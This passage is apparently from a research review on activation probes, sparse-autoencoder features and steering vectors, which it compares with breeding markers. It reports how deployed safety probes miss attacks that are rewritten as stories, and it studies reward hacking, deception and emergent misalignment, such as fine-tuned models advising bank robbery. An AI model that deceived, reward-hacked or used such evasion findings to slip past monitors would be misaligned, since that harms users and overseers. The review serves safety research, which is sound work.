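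Other accidental patterns probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe based on asking the model whether it has just lied was nearly perfect on the format test and two similar ones, but had an AUC of 0.171 when both answers followed the character instruction.

### Probes in deployed systems

AI companies now use probes on whole activations to monitor their products, mainly because the model has already computed the activations, so the probes need little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google deployed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on several other kinds, including prompts of up to a million tokens. The table compares three of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the prompts directly.

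| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

The simplest probe failed on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +10 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is +0.1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest moving average solves this problem but creates many false alarms, since a long harmless prompt has many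 chances to score highly somewhere. The chosen probe passes each activation through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest.

This probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its overall error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, was slightly higher, at 2.6% against 2.0%. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

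Anthropic tested a similar combination on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe checked every conversation for signs of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a language model for a second check. The combined system flagged 0.05% of requests and used about a fortieth of the computation needed for a language model to check everything. Testers spent 1,736 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious weakness.

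In an earlier experiment, Cunningham and colleagues varied how many of the model's layers the probe used. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time when the probe used activations from every layer, and more often when it used fewer. This is some of the best evidence from a practical system for using all the available information, although the researchers did not compare the probe with one based on SAE features.

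Newer monitoring systems also use probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a review by another model. The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026).

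Research priorities have moved in the same direction. The DeepMind team lowered the priority of SAE research after its 2025 results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components and now works more on immediate safety problems, including monitoring activations. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down.

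Activations are not always the best source of information. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes for hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output was at least competitive with the probe. The probe's advantage was that it could warn of a hallucination before the model had written anything.

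### What features can find without labels

A probe can only detect a property that someone has thought of and labelled. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when researchers do not know what they are looking for. For example, a researcher can ask which of thousands of features predict the number of clicks on a headline, and then read their descriptions. A linear probe might predict the clicks better, but researchers could not explain them from its thousands of weights. Similarly, the *DGAT1* discovery showed breeders how one gene affects milk fat, while genomic prediction is more useful for choosing bulls but does not identify any genes.

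Features can also help researchers find mistakes in a dataset. Early in the DeepMind project, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to represent question marks. The team checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, so the features probably contributed to the whole-activation probe's excellent results on unfamiliar prompts.

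Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. One feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it mostly responded to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space.

Another feature repeatedly differed from the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, often because the labels were wrong. A vote by three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, this single feature was much more accurate than a whole-activation probe, which had learned some of the mistakes from its training data.

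Features made these flaws easier to find, but researchers could have found them without features. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also scored punctuation highest. Logistic regression also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. Feature descriptions can also be misleading. A feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

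### Where the comparison with breeding fails

A marker is a physical place in the genome, so every laboratory that reads it correctly gets the same result, whereas SAE features depend on how researchers train the SAE and on the text they use. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that an SAE computes its feature values with a quick approximation, which is least accurate when features occur together or when one is a special case of another. Marker-assisted selection failed mainly because the known loci explained too little of the variation, but an SAE can also fail because it measures the right concept badly or has no feature for it. The poor SAE results are therefore weaker evidence against using a few concepts than the livestock results are against using a few loci.

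Labels for deception are also much less reliable than milk records. Luck affects a cow's yield on a given day, but it averages out over a bull's many daughters. Errors in deception labels are often systematic, because researchers usually create the examples by telling a model to deceive, which may differ from deception that a model begins on its own. Researchers also disagree about what counts as deception. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gives in its normal role, so they count a model that plays a flat-earther on request as lying. A company that wanted to ignore harmless role-play would need different labels.

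Real examples of serious misbehaviour may be very rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which are easy to collect, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 over using equal numbers of each. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many generated examples made the probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for a language model, so subtler misbehaviour may need more examples.

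Breeders also have more warning when their predictions are going out of date, because a herd changes over generations and new records keep arriving. The prompts that a language model receives can change overnight, when a company allows longer inputs or someone publishes a new jailbreak. Some users also deliberately try to defeat the detector. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite cyberattack requests as stories, the probe they chose missed 42% of them, compared with 9% of ordinary short attacks.

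## Changing language models through a few features

Breeders change a herd by choosing which animals become parents. A marker helps them as long as it predicts breeding value, even if it has no effect on the trait. Engineers can change a language model's internals directly by adding a direction to the activations or removing one, including during training. For this to change the model's behavior as intended, the direction must affect that behavior as well as predict it. If a marker merely accompanies a gene for high milk yield, editing a cow's DNA at the marker would not give her more milk. Similarly, changing a direction that predicts deception may leave a model just as deceptive.

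The most common intervention is steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations at one layer while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. The direction can be an SAE feature, or researchers can compute it from whole activations, usually as the mean difference. This is the average activation over texts that show a concept minus the average over texts that do not.

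### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Suppose a concept raises one number in the activation by 1 on average and does not affect a second number. Both numbers also vary for other reasons, some of them shared, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A probe that reads only the first number detects the concept with an AUC of 0.76. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number cancels much of the shared noise and raises the AUC to 0.88. But pushing the activation along the new probe's direction also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept. Similarly, breeders predict a cow's genetic merit better when they correct her record for her herd's average, but lowering that average would not improve her genetic merit.

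Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these two extremes:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, and Σ describes how the numbers in the activation vary together among texts with the same label. For yes-or-no labels, a ridge probe has the same direction if λ is scaled to match. As λ grows, the correction for shared noise weakens and the direction approaches that of Δμ.

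They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare directions fairly, they scaled each push to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, it had about the same effect, so a direction that works well for probing can also work for steering.

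Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain when steering works by approximating its effect as a product:

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much a push along the direction changes the model's output. Responsiveness depends on whether words that express the concept already have some chance of coming next. Alignment measures whether the push favours those words over others. In tests with 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the concept less likely.

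An activation has thousands of numbers, but the output was sensitive mainly to changes in about 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model. Those directions also varied with the text. In most of the models, the directions that best promoted the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 would mean identical. A fixed steering direction therefore has some of the weakness of a linkage equilibrium marker, whose alleles breeders have to match to the QTL again in every family.

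Shafran and Geva therefore trained probes that could use only directions with a strong effect on the output. Median steering scores rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found, across 24 families of concepts, that steering was stronger when a concept was represented in a form closely tied to the model's output. Researchers can therefore partly predict the gap between detecting a concept and controlling it, and can reduce that gap by training for both.

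### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It used two sizes of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts at each of two layers. Most methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples. For steering, another language model judged whether each answer included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2, and a low mark on any of the three lowers it sharply.

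| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

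The linear probe detected concepts better than most methods but was one of the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features made them much better detectors but didn't improve steering. Asking the model to include the concept worked best. Stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions, whichever direction the researchers used.

The concepts came from descriptions of the SAE's own features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. But many of these descriptions were poor, because they tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor descriptions partly explain the low SAE scores.

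*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) tried to correct this. It labelled features of Gemma 2 9B by comparing when each was active with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites' topics, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had on different concepts in the original benchmark, though still below prompting. This shows that some SAE features are good controls, but not that an engineer with a particular concept in mind will find one, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. They describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" to a model and consider it more useful for research than in products.

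### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Steering has produced its most striking results on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on bad advice has the same effect. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

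In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the 10 that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

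The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions made them behave better. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison, reports that OpenAI reduced misalignment by about 85% by steering SAE features.

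The 10 features had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. No single feature produced the same mixture of bad behaviour as any fine-tuned model, so several features probably contribute to each model's behaviour.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four open models. For each model, they chose 25 to 39 candidate features by reading descriptions of those that harmful fine-tuning had changed. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on the worst of three harmful datasets, and the share when they instead steered an aligned model with its single strongest feature.

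| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Misaligned after fine-tuning | Misaligned with strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 26.7% | 16.3% |

These effects are large, and simply disturbing a model is not enough to produce them. In the three models where the researchers also steered with random features from the same pool, the best results from the random features averaged 0.2% misaligned answers or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen candidates.

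Steering could also reduce misalignment. In a version of Gemma 2 trained on bad medical advice, adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.3%. But it did not make the answers more coherent, and steering worked less well on models trained on bad security advice.

A feature's change in activity during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it would steer the model. A feature's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict its ability to suppress it, because the features that most strongly caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently repair those models. Researchers could find features useful for controlling a model only by testing them one at a time.

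Ordinary training can suppress emergent misalignment without any knowledge of features. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it by training on about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. But the repair may be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a version of GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples. It passed the standard test, but still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled its original coding data.

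### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors (Chen et al., 2025) can be found without a sparse autoencoder. To get an "evil" vector, researchers have a model answer the same questions under an instruction to be evil and under an instruction to be helpful. The vector is the mean difference between the activations in the two sets of answers. Engineers can monitor the model's activations along this vector, subtract it from them while the model writes, or add it to them during fine-tuning, a method called preventive steering.

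Engineers can add an evil direction to a model's activations during training to try to prevent evil behaviour. Suppose a set of bad examples would train the model to move its activations 5 units along that direction. If the engineers add those 5 units themselves, the model can fit the examples without learning to make the move. When they stop adding them after training, the activations should return to roughly where they were before training.

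Kaczér and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B with four harmful datasets. They compared it with mixing in 5% ordinary safe examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probabilities than an aligned model did. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions in the same field as the training data.

| Training data | General: no defence | General: evil vector | General: safe examples | Same field: no defence | Same field: evil vector | Same field: safe examples |
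|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

The evil vector reduced general misalignment by 97% on average, and the safe examples reduced it by 94%. The vector also stopped the model from learning much of the content of three of the datasets. This is welcome when the content is bad advice, but it suggests that a company could not rely on the method to preserve a customer's intended training. The vector did no harm on a benign task, answering questions in Faroese.

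The evil vector did much more damage in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Without the vector, this training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. Accuracy stayed at 66% with a weak vector and fell to 38% at the strength used in the other tests. Mixing in safe examples did not interfere with learning. A vector for one trait can therefore disrupt an unrelated skill, depending on the training method.

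The usual tests can also miss side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) applied preventive steering against hallucination while training three models on hallucinated answers. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed. The hallucination vector changed refusals more than hallucination. Hallucination scores stayed at 70% or higher, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test fell from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

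Much of this may have been repair, since the hallucination data seemed to have weakened the models' refusals. A vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had smaller and less consistent side effects. It raised HarmBench success in Llama from 8% to 12% and lowered it in the smaller Qwen model. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise. The large ones resemble the trade-offs that breeders found with *DGAT1*, and engineers need to test steering for effects on other behaviours as broadly as breeders test a gene.

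### Removing a direction during training

Engineers can also prevent a model from using a direction while it learns. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, as removing labelled concept directions from the activations during fine-tuning. If v has length 1, removing it means replacing h with

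h − (h · v)v

where h · v is the amount of v in the activation. If the model can't use the "evil" direction to fit a set of insecure code, it has to learn the code in some other way, ideally a narrower one. The direction can be an SAE feature or come from whole activations. The method has an obvious risk, because a model may learn the same behaviour through other directions that engineers are not watching.

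*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compared removing features during and after training. The model had learned an unwanted behaviour from examples that warned against it. Setting four SAE features to zero while it generated text had no useful effect, and the behaviour still appeared 88% of the time. Fine-tuning with the same features set to zero reduced this to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. The study concludes that the behaviour depended on many features, so others compensated when four were missing. The four features may instead have accompanied the behaviour without causing it, in which case the extra training may have caused most of the reduction.

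A test on ClinicalBERT, a medical language model, gives better evidence that the choice of features matters. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), blocking features related to artefacts in the data during fine-tuning improved the model's predictions. Blocking the same number of features related to mortality made the predictions worse, so blocking features does not by itself explain the improvement.

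### Does any behaviour have a halothane gene?

The halothane test was useful because one mutation caused the reaction that breeders wanted to eliminate. A direction in a language model would be comparable if adding it produced a behaviour and removing it prevented that behaviour in ordinary use. Experiments that only add a direction cannot establish this, because adding a direction strongly can produce behaviour that normally has other causes. Similarly, injecting cows with growth hormone raises their milk yield, but that does not show that differences in growth hormone explain why some cows give more milk than others.

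Refusal is the best candidate for a behavior controlled by a few features. Wang and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues (2024) as evidence that a few directions can largely describe whether a model refuses a request. However, Tang and colleagues' hallucination vector reduced HarmBench success almost to zero in two Qwen models, but those models still complied with 25% to 43% of the unsafe requests in another test. The vector was not designed to control refusal, so this is only weak evidence that refusal has several independent causes.

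Emergent misalignment seems to depend on a handful of directions. Steering with one feature can produce it or almost remove it, but each model has several such features, with different effects. In this way it is more like milk fat content, where *DGAT1* has a large effect but other loci also matter, than like the halothane reaction.

These few features may seem more important than they are because of how researchers create emergent misalignment. They compare a model before and after brief training on one kind of bad example, so features linked to misalignment are likely to be among those that change most, even though many unrelated features change too. Similarly, large effects were easier to find in the wild boar cross than within commercial herds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy case, since they already knew what the bad behaviour was and could produce it reliably.

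Sycophancy can probably be controlled in more than one way. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge barely resembled the sycophancy vector. Yet the best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model. These vectors could all act through the same mechanism later in the network, so the result does not prove that sycophancy has many separate causes.

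There is too little evidence to tell whether changing a few features would stop deception that a model begins on its own. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, even though the model showed no misalignment on their main test. The feature might therefore help detect such cheating, but this result does not show that removing the feature would stop it.
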